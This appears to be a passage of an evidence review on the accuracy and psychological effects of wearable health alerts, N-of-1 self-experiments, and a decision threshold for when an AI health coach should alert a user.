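The errors were less serious than they appear from the overall figures. Apple's watch detected 53.7% of people with stage 2 hypertension, the more dangerous kind, and 29.6% of those with stage 1. Of the 99 false alerts, 53 went to people whose blood pressure was above normal but below the threshold for hypertension. These people might still benefit from advice about salt or exercise.

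False alerts accumulate over time, but more slowly than they would if each check were independent. If each 30-day check had an independent 7.7% chance of a false alert, 38% of people without hypertension would get at least one false alert over six checks. In a longer study that Apple submitted to the US regulator, the FDA (2025), the figure was about 14%. The feature evidently tends to repeat false alerts for the same people. A second alert to a user is therefore weaker evidence than the first, and a coach should not present it as independent confirmation.

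In a letter to the medical journal *JAMA*, researchers at the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania applied Apple's accuracy figures to a representative survey of American adults. University of Utah Health gives the probability of undiagnosed hypertension in several groups.

| Group | Before | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
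| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

Across all eligible adults, about 69% of those who get an alert would have hypertension, as would about 21% of those who don't, according to MedTech Dive.

The table's probabilities for the two age groups match a calculation that uses the same sensitivity and specificity for both. But Apple found higher sensitivity and lower specificity in people aged 60 or over than in younger people. An alert to an older user is therefore probably somewhat less likely to be right than the table shows, although it would still be right more often than not.

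The last column matters most for a coach that stays silent. In a group of 1,000 wearers aged 60 or over, 450 of whom have undiagnosed hypertension, about 185 of the 450 get an alert and 265 don't. Another 508 people get no alert because their blood pressure is below the threshold. A coach that told all 773 unalerted users that their blood pressure looked fine would be wrong for about a third of them.

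A user who gets no alert should still have their blood pressure checked on the usual schedule. According to University of Utah Health, guidelines recommend screening every year from age 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors.

Hypertension is nevertheless a good candidate for alerts, because a confirmatory test is cheap and safe. Apple asks alerted users to take cuff readings at home for seven days and then talk to a doctor. For most people, a false alert should cause no more than a week of mild inconvenience. A true alert can lead to treatment for a condition that rarely causes symptoms before a heart attack or stroke.

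Checking alerts with a cuff limits false alarms, but it doesn't prevent overdiagnosis. Some people with confirmed stage 1 hypertension would never have come to harm, and cuff readings can't identify them. Apple's validation measured only the alerts' accuracy. To find out whether the alerts prevent heart attacks and strokes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to groups with or without the feature and follow them for years, as the LOOP trial did with AF screening.

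### Insulin resistance trends

The evidence for Google's insulin resistance feature is weaker. Its WEAR-ME study used HOMA-IR as the blood-based index, which is calculated from fasting glucose and insulin. The most detailed account of accuracy without blood tests is second-hand. *Can a Watch Detect Insulin Resistance?* (Budhraja, 2026), an article on the website of a company that sells health-data software, quotes the study's *Nature* paper as reporting 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity for wearable data and demographic information, rising to 76% and 84% when routine blood tests are added.

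At the lower figures, a positive result multiplies the odds of insulin resistance by 3, while Apple's alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by about 5. If 150 of 1,000 wearers are insulin resistant, the model would flag 90 of them and miss 60. It would also flag 170 people who aren't insulin resistant, so about one flag in three would be right.

These figures may not apply to the feature Google sells, which uses a later model. At the end of August 2026, Budhraja wrote that Google had not published accuracy figures for it. The feature also reports a trend instead of a yes or no, which can be useful even when the absolute level is uncertain. WEAR-ME's sensitivity and specificity don't measure how well changes in the estimate follow changes in the body.

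Insulin resistance is harder to confirm than high blood pressure. The most accurate test is a lengthy procedure that only research facilities carry out. HOMA-IR needs just a blood sample, but repeated measurements of the same person vary by about 23.5%. WEAR-ME classed anyone with a HOMA-IR above 2.9 as insulin resistant. A person whose true value is 2.9 could easily get 2.2 on one occasion and 3.6 on another, so a follow-up test may not show whether a borderline flag was right.

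The model did much better in people who were both obese and sedentary, with a reported sensitivity of 93% and an adjusted specificity of 95%. Budhraja does not specify whether this required blood tests. If the result holds for wearable data alone, a flag would be most reliable in the people who have most to gain from preventing diabetes. However, a doctor would already advise most of them to exercise more and lose weight. A flag would therefore help them mainly by getting them to follow that advice or have a blood test they would otherwise have skipped, and accuracy figures don't measure whether it does.

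## Anxiety, sleep and reassurance

An alert can change how a person feels even if it never leads to an appointment. The main concern is that it starts a loop:

1. The watch sends an alert about an irregular pulse.
2. The wearer pays closer attention to their heart and notices skipped beats or a tight chest that they would usually have ignored.
3. Worry makes the heart beat faster and harder, which adds to the sensations.
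4. The wearer checks their heart rate or records an ECG, perhaps many times a day.
5. Some of the new readings look unusual, by chance or because of the worry, and the wearer is back at step 2.

The readings in step 5 can occur by chance. If each reading has a 2.3% chance of being more than 2 SDs above baseline when nothing is wrong, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of 30 independent readings will be that high. Normal readings can also keep the loop going, because a wearer who feels relief after each one has a reason to take another.

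The loop can start without an alert. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a 27-year-old man with no known illness who sought emergency care for chest pain and panic after reading too much into unremarkable ECGs from his smartwatch. A silent coach would not have prevented this, because he could still record and read the ECGs himself.

One case shows the loop is possible, but not how common it is. *Symptom Preoccupation in Atrial Fibrillation and its Association With Quality of Life*, a survey of about 400 patients, found that those who were more preoccupied with their symptoms also had worse symptoms. Each additional standard deviation of preoccupation was associated with 67% more AF-related health care visits. Both results fit the loop, but severe symptoms would also make people preoccupied, and a one-time survey can't distinguish between the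 two explanations.

### Worry after heart alerts

In a Michigan study, 32 of 76 people reported anxiety about an irregular-heartbeat notification, and few of the 76 turned out to have atrial fibrillation (AF). *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure* (Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues, 2023) drew on a larger project, MIPACT, which gave 6,765 patients an Apple Watch and a home blood pressure cuff. The researchers asked only the 2,615 who enrolled between March and July 2019 to get in touch after any such notification, and 97 did. Eleven did not qualify, mostly because they were under 22 or had already had AF or a stroke, which left 86.

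The researchers were able to assess 76 of them, using a version of the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale. Twenty-six had mild anxiety about the notification and six had moderate anxiety. Of the 59 people who sent in at least one watch ECG, 52 had a normal rhythm. Five people were diagnosed with AF, and medical records showed one more case over the next three years.

These results provide little evidence about watches, because the blood pressure cuff alone produced 71 of the 86 notifications and the watch alone produced one. The share with anxiety, 42%, may also be too high, because people who weren't worried by a notification had less reason to contact the researchers. Some of the anxious people might also have scored just as high without a notification. In a separate trial, about a third of stroke patients had at least mild anxiety on the standard GAD-7 before they received a watch (Otabil,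 Dai and colleagues, 2023, *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients*). Pastapur and colleagues did not measure anxiety again once people had their ECG results, so it is unclear how long the anxiety lasted.

*Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (Rosman, Lampert and colleagues, 2024) did include a comparison group. The study surveyed 172 patients who already had AF, 83 of whom used a wearable. The wearable users monitored their symptoms more than non-users, were more preoccupied with them and had more concerns about their treatment. One in five users felt anxious and always contacted their doctor after an irregular rhythm notification. Users also had more AF-related tests and procedures, as in the Utah cohort described earlier.

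UNC Health's *Wearable Devices Can Increase Health Anxiety. Could They Adversely Affect Health?* (2024), the university's announcement of the study, describes it as the first to show that wearables "can significantly amplify anxiety". The study's design can't support that claim, because people who worry about their heart have more reason to buy a watch. According to Patient Care Online's *Individuals with Atrial Fibrillation Who Use Wearable Devices Report Heightened Symptom Monitoring*, the study also counted people as users if they had ever used a wearable, even if they had stopped. The study does show that wearable users with atrial fibrillation are more worried than other patients with the condition, which a coach's developer should know whatever the cause.

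In the Pulsewatch trial, researchers at the University of Massachusetts randomly assigned stroke survivors to use a Samsung watch that checked for atrial fibrillation or to go without one. *Anxiety, patient activation, and quality of life among stroke survivors prescribed smartwatches* (Paul, Tran and colleagues, 2023) compared 54 people who had the watch for 30 days with 56 who had no heart monitoring. Anxiety scores on the GAD-7 rose by 1.41 points more in the watch group after adjustment for differences between the groups, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to 3.0 points (calculated from the published standard error). Without the adjustment, the difference was 1.55 points and statistically significant.

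Paul and colleagues conclude that prescribing the watches "does not adversely affect" anxiety. That is too strong, because the data are compatible with a rise of 3 points on a scale where 5 points separate no anxiety from mild anxiety. The trial provides even less evidence about alerts, which only six people received. It also can't show how people react to their first watch, because this was the trial's second phase. In the first, the researchers had assigned 90 of the original 120 participants to wear the watch for two weeks, so the second phase mostly compared people who had a watch for another month with people who gave theirs back.

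*False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches are Associated with Decreased Perceived Physical Well-being* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023) compared ten people who received false AF alerts in the first phase with 70 who received none. Anxiety did not rise significantly after false alerts, and the estimate was a slight fall. But the ten people's ratings of their own physical health fell by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale relative to the others, and they lost confidence in managing their symptoms. Almost all of the fall in perceived health came from the five people who had received more than two false alerts.

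The researchers did not assign the alerts at random. Of the 35 false alerts, 19 came from noisy sensor data, but 11 came from other irregular heartbeats, which people can sometimes feel, so some participants may have felt less healthy because of their heartbeat rather than the alert. Still, the result suggests that studies should measure more than anxiety, because a person can come to see themselves as ill without scoring as anxious on the GAD-7.

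### Experiments with false feedback

Researchers can separate the effect of a message from the effect of the body by giving people feedback unrelated to their actual state. In one experiment, 63 people with insomnia were randomly assigned to be told that they had slept badly (32 people) or well (31 people). By evening, those told they had slept badly felt less alert (by 0.79 standard deviations) and more sleepy or fatigued (by 0.55 standard deviations) than those told they had slept well. Mood and alertness had also risen more during the morning in the group told they had slept well.

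Performance on a reaction-time test of sustained attention differed by only 0.12 SDs, which was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on performance. It also had no group without feedback, so it doesn't show whether the bad report made people feel worse, the good report made them feel better, or both.

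Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, gave 54 healthy sleepers a false sleep score, either good or poor, and presented it as a true reflection of their usual sleep. They measured how active participants' minds were before sleep, immediately after the score and a week later, and collected sleep diaries for a week before and a week after it. They found no significant differences between the groups. If the groups were equal in size, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger.

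The two results don't conflict, because one experiment measured how people with insomnia felt during the day, and the other measured how healthy people felt at bedtime and how they slept. Robson and colleagues also gave a single score, while a tracker gives a new one every morning. The experiments provide good evidence that a report of poor sleep can make some people feel more tired, but no evidence that it makes them sleep worse.

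When a coach sends a message about sleep and then asks how the user feels, some of the tiredness the user reports may come from the message. A coach that takes the answer as confirmation of a bad night would be treating the effect of its own message as evidence.

With users' consent, a developer could randomly delay messages about small, harmless deviations and compare how people feel with and without them. No one could reasonably send people false warnings of a heart condition to see how they react.

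### Sleep scores and orthosomnia

Surveys of people who track their sleep are more favourable than the studies of heart patients. Dion, Porteous and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, analysed a 2021 survey of 1,200 Canadians, 231 of whom had used a wearable to track their sleep. Of these, 102 reported a positive effect on their sleep, 111 no effect and ten a negative effect. Their answers about stress were almost identical.

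The answer scale favoured the wearables because it offered three positive options and only one negative, with no "somewhat negative" for users who felt slightly worse. But even without the 31 people who answered "somewhat positive", there were 71 positive answers and ten negative ones, so the scale can't explain the whole gap.

These answers show only what users believe the wearables did. The same users slept about an hour less than other respondents and took 13 minutes longer to fall asleep. People who sleep badly are more likely to buy a wearable, so this doesn't prove that wearables harm sleep. After Dion and colleagues adjusted for diagnosed sleep disorders, only the difference in sleep duration remained. Respondents reported whether they had ever used a wearable, so some users may have stopped years before the nights they described.

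*Sleep in the age of technology* (Berge, Lundekvam and colleagues, 2026) reports how 461 current or former users of sleep apps answered a Norwegian survey in September 2024. Most of them used a smartwatch. The survey asked about the apps' good and bad effects on the same five-point scale. The paper's overall percentages repeat the figures for men, so the table below combines the answers of men and women.

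| Share who agreed that the app | All users | Aged 18–35 | Aged 66 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught them a lot about their sleep | 48% | 50% | 47% |
| Improved their sleep | 13% | 16% | 7% |
| Made them more worried about their sleep | 16% | 23% | 5% |
| Made them stressed about their sleep | 13% | 23% | 2% |
| Led to worse sleep | 3% | 3% | 0% |

More users became worried (76) than slept better (61), although few slept worse (12). The balance of good and bad effects therefore depends heavily on what a survey asks. Someone who slept the same but worried more would probably have answered "no impact" when the Canadian survey asked about sleep. Only 20% of those invited to the Norwegian survey took part, and the invitation mentioned sleep and mental health, which may have attracted people with problems in those areas.

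Older users seem to mind tracking less. In *Night Watch*, a 2026 survey of 103 older adults who use sleep trackers, 54% disagreed that tracking caused them stress or anxiety, and 84% thought the benefits outweighed the frustrations. People who found tracking stressful may already have stopped, so surveys of current users will tend to miss them.

Doctors coined the term orthosomnia for a fixation on perfect sleep as measured by a tracker. Dion and colleagues describe how it can worsen insomnia. A person who wants a higher score may spend longer in bed, lie awake for more of that time and become more anxious about sleep. *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, a trial protocol, suggests that comparing users with the general population may contribute to the problem, but it offers no data on this.

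Estimates of the prevalence of orthosomnia depend on what researchers count. MedBound Times' *Sleep Tracking and ‘Sleepmaxxing’ Change Bedtime Behaviors* (2026) reports that 76% of American adults in a survey had lost sleep worrying about sleep problems, and it equates such worry with orthosomnia. But that figure would include someone who lay awake worrying about insomnia and had never owned a tracker, so it can't be used as an estimate of orthosomnia.

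The Norwegian answers give a rough range for how common orthosomnia was among app users. The share was 16% if being more worried about sleep because of an app is enough to count, and at most 3% if the app must also have made their sleep worse. The survey cannot show that these users had orthosomnia, because it had no question about whether they were fixated on their scores. A better estimate would come from asking tracker users how much distress their scores cause, what they do in response and whether it disrupts their lives.

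### False reassurance

A user can also worry too little. If a coach has sent no alert, or an app has labelled a reading "normal", the user may take this as an all-clear and ignore a symptom.

Some of the reassurance that wearables provide is valuable. In *Patient Perspectives on Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management*, people with AF said it was reassuring to be able to check their heart rhythm when they suspected an episode. In the interview study *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, a normal result from the watch's algorithm also made people feel safe, while an abnormal one could cause anxiety. But some participants had symptoms that passed before they could record an ECG. A normal recording made five minutes later makes such a person feel just as safe, even though it missed the event.

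How much comfort a user should take from silence depends on what the detector misses. Suppose a user has palpitations and a 20% chance of having AF. If the watch has a 68% chance of detecting it, as in the Fitbit study, and false alerts are very rare, the probability of AF without a notification is

0.20 × 0.32 / (0.20 × 0.32 + 0.80) = 7%

If the watch gives no alert, the probability that the user has atrial fibrillation falls from 20% to about 7%, or one in 14. But if the user's episodes last only ten minutes, the watch would almost never detect them, so the probability would stay close to 20%.

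Users may also take a normal result as reassurance about a condition the device doesn't check for. A watch ECG can show a normal rhythm during a heart attack. A normal resting heart rate gives no information about a new lump, and a good sleep score doesn't explain why someone is exhausted every afternoon.

The interviews show that normal results reassure people, but they don't show whether that reassurance led anyone to delay seeing a doctor. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who develop symptoms and compare how long they wait to seek care with and without a normal reading. Such a study would need many participants, because few people develop a serious symptom in a given month. Until someone measures the delay, the case for caution rests mainly on the known rate of missed conditions.

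### Who is at risk, and what a coach can know

Worry is probably most likely to harm people who already watch their symptoms closely, including many people with AF, and those who receive repeated false alerts. Among people who track their sleep, younger adults report the most worry. Insomnia is a less certain risk factor. In the Norwegian survey by Berge and colleagues, 19% of users with insomnia became more worried, compared with 14% of the others, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for age, sex and education.

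Several other characteristics do little to predict worry. Otabil and colleagues found no significant difference in anxiety between stroke patients who had owned a smartwatch before the Pulsewatch trial and those who had not. *Self-reported efficacy in patient-physician interaction in relation to anxiety, patient activation* (Mehawej, Tran and colleagues, 2023) found no link between anxiety and confidence in dealing with doctors. *Understanding patient preferences, experiences and engagement with ambulatory heart rhythm monitoring*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 104 stroke patients with smartwatches in which anxiety did not differ by age. All of these groups were small, so the studies could have missed modest differences.

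Even if a trait such as income is associated with anxiety, that may be a poor reason to profile users. *Income in Relation to Psychosocial Factors Among Stroke Survivors using Smartwatches* found more anxiety among patients with low incomes, but anxiety is more common among people with low incomes in general. A coach that guessed a user's income from their address or phone would intrude on their privacy without learning how they react to alerts.

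Age is easier to obtain but not much more useful. If a coach stopped sending sleep messages to everyone aged 18 to 35, this would cover 39 of the 76 Norwegian users who became more worried. It would miss the other 37, who were older, and would also cover 127 young users who did not report more worry.

Asking the user is less intrusive and probably more accurate. During setup, a coach can ask whether the user wants to hear about small changes or only those that may need action, and it can ask again after the first few alerts. The answer is an imperfect guide, because a very anxious user may choose to receive everything. If a user records ten ECGs a day, the reason could be anxiety or frequent palpitations, so the coach should ask why before it changes anything.

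The risk of false reassurance, by contrast, is highest for people who are likely to have an undetected condition, which for several conditions means older users. For example, among users who get no hypertension alert, older users are still much more likely to have hypertension than younger ones. Older users may therefore need less protection from worry about sleep scores but clearer warnings about what getting no alert means.

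A coach can tell every user which conditions a feature looks for and how often the feature misses them, without needing a psychological profile. If a user reports fainting or chest pain, the coach should recommend urgent medical care even when every reading is normal.

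## Finding out whether a change matters for one person

A user who learns that their heart rate was unusually high last night will probably want to know why, and whether to do anything about it. One night's data is rarely enough to answer either question, because other things also changed that day and unusual readings tend to return to normal by themselves.

### Why one unusual night is weak evidence

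Possible causes tend to occur together. *Individual-centric N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Wiehn and Konigorski, 2026) describes a healthy man in Berlin who recorded his mood, drinks and social contacts every eight hours for three months and gave up alcohol for January. He drank more on days off and in company, and his mood was also better at those times. He had company in 15% of the eight-hour periods in January, compared with 28% in the rest of the study. A simple comparison of his mood with and without alcohol would therefore mix up the effects of drinking and company.

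In this case, adjusting for the other causes hardly changed the result. Before adjustment, his mood was 0.07 points better in January on a scale from −2 to 2. The adjusted effect of abstinence was 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.15. But the researchers could adjust only for what he had recorded. A user who tested resting heart rate this way would also have to allow for the season, since resting heart rate peaked in the first week of January in the Fitbit data.

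It is also hard to tell why many people's hearts beat faster on weekend nights. Soltani and colleagues mention alcohol and socialising as possible reasons, but late dinners and late bedtimes could have the same effect.

The other problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme reading to be followed by a less extreme one. Suppose a user has a baseline of 56 beats per minute, an SD of 3 and a correlation of 0.5 between one night and the next. One night their heart rate averages 63.5, which is 7.5 beats above baseline. The expected deviation on the next night is

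0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75 beats

whatever the user does. If readings follow a bell curve, there is a 93% chance that the second night will be lower than the first. A coach that advised rest after every such night would seem to have helped almost every time, and so would a coach that advised eating more cheese.

To find out whether rest helps, the coach would have to compare nights after it advised rest with nights after an equally high reading when it gave no advice. If rest lowered heart rate by one extra beat per minute, the comparison would need just over 100 nights of each kind. One person has only about two such high readings a year by chance, so no user could complete the test alone. A developer could run the comparison across many users by randomly withholding the advice, a design called a micro-randomised trial. Daza (2026) explains in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case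 Designs* that such a trial estimates the average effect across people, which may not be the effect on any one of them.

*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes the same mistake in people who test a medicine on themselves. They stop taking it when their symptoms are worst and likely to improve anyway, then restart when they feel well and are likely to get worse. Both changes make the medicine seem to cause the symptoms. Fixing the schedule for stopping and restarting in advance prevents this.

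### How an N-of-1 trial works

An N-of-1 trial is an experiment on one person, who alternates between conditions in a planned, usually random order. Its main features each deal with a particular source of error:

- Several periods of each condition make it less likely that one coincidence, such as a cold, decides the result.
- A random order stops the user from choosing wine on evenings that were going to be late anyway. It also means that regression to the mean affects both conditions equally, on average.
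- A washout, or gap between test periods, lets the effect of one condition fade before the next begins. Any effect that lingers is called carryover.
- The user or device measures the outcome in the same way in every period, including the uneventful ones.
- The analysis allows for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring days to resemble each other.

One of the simple models that Daza gives can be written for this case as

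heart rate = a + b × wine + c × previous heart rate + random variation

where wine is 1 on a wine night and 0 on a dry one. The effect of wine is b, and c accounts for autocorrelation. A further term for wine in the previous period would test for carryover.

Ignoring autocorrelation makes a trial look more precise than it is. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, seven consecutive nights carried about as much information as three independent ones. If a user drank every evening for one week and abstained for another, an analysis that treated all 14 nights as independent would find a statistically significant difference about one time in five even if alcohol had no effect.

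Frequent measurements don't make up for having few test nights to compare. Daza describes a trial in which two researchers tested whether a short night raised their own blood glucose. It had eight three-day periods. On the first night of each, the participant slept either no more than four hours or at least six, and then had two nights of normal sleep as a washout. Only one of the two supplied enough data to analyse. The sensor took about 100 readings a day, but there were only eight test nights. The initial analysis found a small rise in glucose after short nights (p = 0.02). When the researchers revised the model, other factors explained most of the variation and the effect disappeared (p = 0.66).

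### A trial of evening wine

A user who usually drinks two glasses of wine on Tuesdays and Fridays may wonder whether the wine explains some high readings. The coach can test this without asking them to drink more than usual, and it should never ask them to do that. It should not offer the test to anyone who is pregnant, dependent on alcohol or taking a medicine that interacts with alcohol.

Each week for eight weeks, the user drinks wine on just one of two test nights, Tuesday or Friday, and doesn't drink on any other night. The coach randomly picks four weeks for Tuesday wine and four for Friday wine. There are always at least two dry nights between test nights. The user keeps dinner, exercise and bedtime as similar as possible, and the coach withholds the comparison until the end so that early results don't influence the user's behaviour.

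The table shows invented results, in beats per minute during sleep.

| Week | Tuesday | Friday | Wine minus dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 (dry) | 62 (wine) | +7 |
| 2 | 59 (wine) | 58 (dry) | +1 |
| 3 | 63 (wine) | 56 (dry) | +7 |
| 4 | 57 (dry) | 60 (wine) | +3 |
| 5 | 58 (wine) | 59 (dry) | −1 |
| 6 | 54 (dry) | 63 (wine) | +9 |
| 7 | 56 (dry) | 62 (wine) | +6 |
| 8 | 61 (wine) | 57 (dry) | +4 |

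Heart rate averaged 61.0 beats per minute on wine nights and 56.5 on dry ones, a difference of 4.5. After allowing for the day of the week, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.9 to 7.1, so wine very probably raises this user's heart rate. Heart rate was 1.75 beats per minute higher on Fridays than on Tuesdays regardless of wine, but the balanced schedule keeps this from distorting the result. Autocorrelation matters little because the test nights are at least three days apart, which reduces a night-to-night correlation of 0.5 to about 0.1.

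A typical user's results would be slightly noisier than these. With an SD of 3 beats, the interval would usually extend about 3.4 beats on either side of the estimate. An effect of 2 beats would take around 33 weeks to detect reliably, and few people would want to plan their drinking for that long to explain such a small change.

The user also knows when they have had wine, though expectations probably affect sleeping heart rate less than they affect a symptom score. If wine leads to a later bedtime, the trial measures the combined effect of the wine and the later bedtime.

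### Whether individual testing helps people

An N-of-1 trial can give a correct answer without improving anyone's health. To test whether people benefit from these trials, researchers randomly assign some people to an N-of-1 trial and others to usual care. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) found 12 such studies, eight with published results. Only one showed a benefit in its main outcome, and it had not truly randomised its participants. Most were too small to detect a modest benefit.

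In *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials*, Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues report on the PREEMPT trial, which included 215 people with chronic muscle or joint pain. Each person in the testing group chose two treatments with their clinician, and an app put the treatment periods in random order and asked about pain every day. After six months, pain interfered with life slightly less in the testing group than under usual care, by 1.36 points on a scale from 41 to 78 (95% confidence interval from a benefit of 2.91 to a harm of 0.19). The testing group did report being more involved in decisions about medication.

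One reason for the weak result may be that few patients got a clear answer. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* (Kravitz, Marois and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up of 87 people who had completed their tests. Only 24% had a statistically clear difference in pain between their two treatments. For three people, the clear result contradicted their initial preference, and none of them switched to the better treatment.

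In the I-STOP-AFib study, Marcus, Modrow and colleagues tested personal triggers of atrial fibrillation (AF) in people whose episodes come and go (*Individualized Studies of Triggers of Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation*). Participants chose a suspected trigger, such as caffeine, alcohol or short sleep, and were asked to seek or avoid it in random one-week blocks for six weeks. An app then gave them the probability that the trigger affected their AF. People in a control group only monitored their AF. Of the 446 people who started the study, 320 completed it.

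In the American Heart Association's *I-STOP-Afib* (2021), quality of life, the main outcome, did not clearly improve. The difference was 2.0 points in favour of testing, with a confidence interval from −0.9 to 5.0. But in the four weeks after getting their results, people in the testing group reported 40% fewer AF episodes than the control group. People most often suspected caffeine, but across all the individual tests, only alcohol clearly raised the risk.

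The fall in episodes is encouraging, but participants reported their own episodes and knew which group they were in. In a separate analysis of the trial's data, the result depended on how episodes were measured. The American College of Cardiology's *Individualized Studies of Triggers of Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation* (2021), a summary of the trial, reports that each one-step drop in sleep quality raised the odds of a self-reported episode the next day by 15%. For episodes confirmed by a mobile ECG, the increase was 4% and not statistically significant. The ECGs may have missed some episodes, or people may have been more likely to notice palpitations after a bad night.

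More recent work has not changed the overall conclusion. *Randomized Personalized Trial for Stress Management Compared to Standard of Care* (Goodwin, Chandereng and colleagues, 2026) studied 212 people with high stress. Half tried meditation, yoga and brisk walking in scheduled two-week blocks and received a report on which had worked best for them. The others used the same three methods as they liked. Stress fell by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale in the first group and by 0.31 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.496).

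Only 41 of the 81 people who received a recommendation and chose a method followed the recommendation. About 29 would have matched it by chance, given how popular each method was. People who followed the recommendation had less stress than the standard-care group, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and people who follow advice may differ in other ways. The recommendations may also have been unreliable, because one method would have had the best score even if all three worked equally well.

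Individual testing is also pointless if everyone responds alike. *A Series of Personalized Melatonin Supplement Interventions for Poor Sleep* (Butler, Chandereng and colleagues, 2025) reports 60 N-of-1 trials of two melatonin doses and a placebo, using Fitbits to measure sleep duration. Participants took the three treatments in the order ABCCBA or CBAABC. This gave each treatment the same average position, so a steady improvement over time could not favour any of them. Neither dose lengthened sleep, and the effects barely differed between people. Butler and colleagues conclude that further N-of-1 trials of melatonin for poor sleep are unnecessary.

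The most persuasive case for individual testing is SAMSON, the trial that Howard and colleagues ran in 60 people who had given up statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Each participant received four months' supply of a statin, four of an identical placebo and four empty bottles, in random order, and scored their symptoms daily from 0 to 100. The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The share of the extra symptoms that also occurred on placebo was

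(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) = 0.89

or 0.90 in the published analysis. Most of the symptoms therefore came from taking a tablet and expecting harm, which is called the nocebo effect. Timing did not reveal the cause either. Symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped the statin and on 60% of those when they stopped the placebo.

Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again. That is a lot for people who had not intended to restart, but the trial had no control group, so it is unclear how many would have restarted anyway. The ratio of 0.90 is also for the whole group. The researchers had planned to calculate one for each person, but some had fewer symptoms on the statin than without tablets. This made their ratios meaningless, so even a year of daily scores may not give a clear answer for one person.

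### What these trials cannot settle

Samuel and colleagues recommend N-of-1 trials for stable, chronic conditions and for treatments that start and stop working quickly. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* adds that they are most suitable when there is real uncertainty about which option is better. Drinking wine in the evening meets these requirements, but endurance training does not, because it can take months to lower heart rate and the effect lingers. Vaccination is also unsuitable because it can't be undone to repeat the test.

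Rare events provide too little data. Someone who has two AF episodes a year has about an 80% chance of having none in a six-week trial. Trials are also unsuitable for urgent events such as fainting, because alternating weeks with and without coffee would delay the medical care the user needs.

An N-of-1 trial also can't diagnose a disease. It tests the effect of something the user can start and stop, which isn't possible with an overactive thyroid. If the thyroid had slowly raised this user's heart rate from 52 to 56 over the past year, it would be 4 beats higher on both wine nights and dry nights. The trial would still correctly find that wine adds 4.5 beats, and the user might wrongly conclude that wine explained the whole rise.

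### What a coach can do without a trial

Most deviations don't justify an eight-week experiment. The easiest alternative is to wait for another night's data. Suppose the 7.5-beat rise is either chance or the start of an illness that will keep heart rate 7.5 beats above baseline for several days. The probability that heart rate will be at least 6 beats above baseline the next night is 19% if the rise was chance and 72% if it was illness. A second high night therefore multiplies the odds of illness by almost 4, and a lower night cuts them to about a third. If the probability of illness was 10% after the first night, a second high night would raise it to 29%. How long the coach can safely wait depends on what the illness might be.

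The coach can also ask one question about context, as Google's Unusual trends experiment does by asking users to log their circumstances. The most useful question is one whose answer would change what the coach does next. If the user in the wine trial had two glasses last night, the expected effect of 4.5 beats leaves 3 of the 7.5 unexplained. That is one SD, and a rise at least that large happens by chance on about one night in six. If they drank nothing, all 7.5 beats are unexplained, which would happen by chance on only about one night in 160. Drinking doesn't rule out an infection, so the coach should still check whether heart rate returns to normal on the next night without alcohol.

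Over time, the answers can show which habits affect this user's readings, but only if the coach also asks on some mornings when the readings are normal, for comparison. If someone drinks on three evenings out of four, about nine of every 12 high readings will follow drinking even if alcohol has no effect.

Software can learn more from such a log by imitating a trial. Daza describes a method that fits a model to a person's ordinary data, then simulates what would have happened if the habit had varied at random. The user doesn't have to follow a strict schedule, but the result depends on the model and on what the user recorded. If late dinners usually accompany wine and the user never logs the dinners, the software may attribute their effect to the wine.

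When a condition is plausible, the coach can suggest checking for it, preferably with an instrument other than the watch. A thermometer can check for fever, a home test can check for COVID-19, and an arm cuff can check for high blood pressure. Looking at the watch again at lunchtime is less helpful because heart rate is normally higher during the day. A normal temperature makes an infection less likely but doesn't rule it out.

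## A rule for speaking or staying silent

A thermometer or a home test can show whether a deviation needs attention, but a coach has to decide whether to suggest one when it has only a probability that something is wrong. Doctors face the same problem when they have to decide whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced a rule for that choice in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, and it works for a coach too.

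### The threshold

The rule compares four outcomes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give each one a value, which for a coach would be:

- U₁ if the coach speaks and the condition is present
- U₂ if the coach speaks and the condition is absent
- U₃ if the coach stays silent and the condition is present
- U₄ if the coach stays silent and the condition is absent

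The benefit of speaking when something is wrong is B = U₁ − U₃. The cost of speaking when nothing is wrong is C = U₄ − U₂. If p is the probability of the condition, speaking has the higher expected value when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C / (B + C)

If B is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. A coach with this threshold accepts up to nine needless alerts for each useful one.

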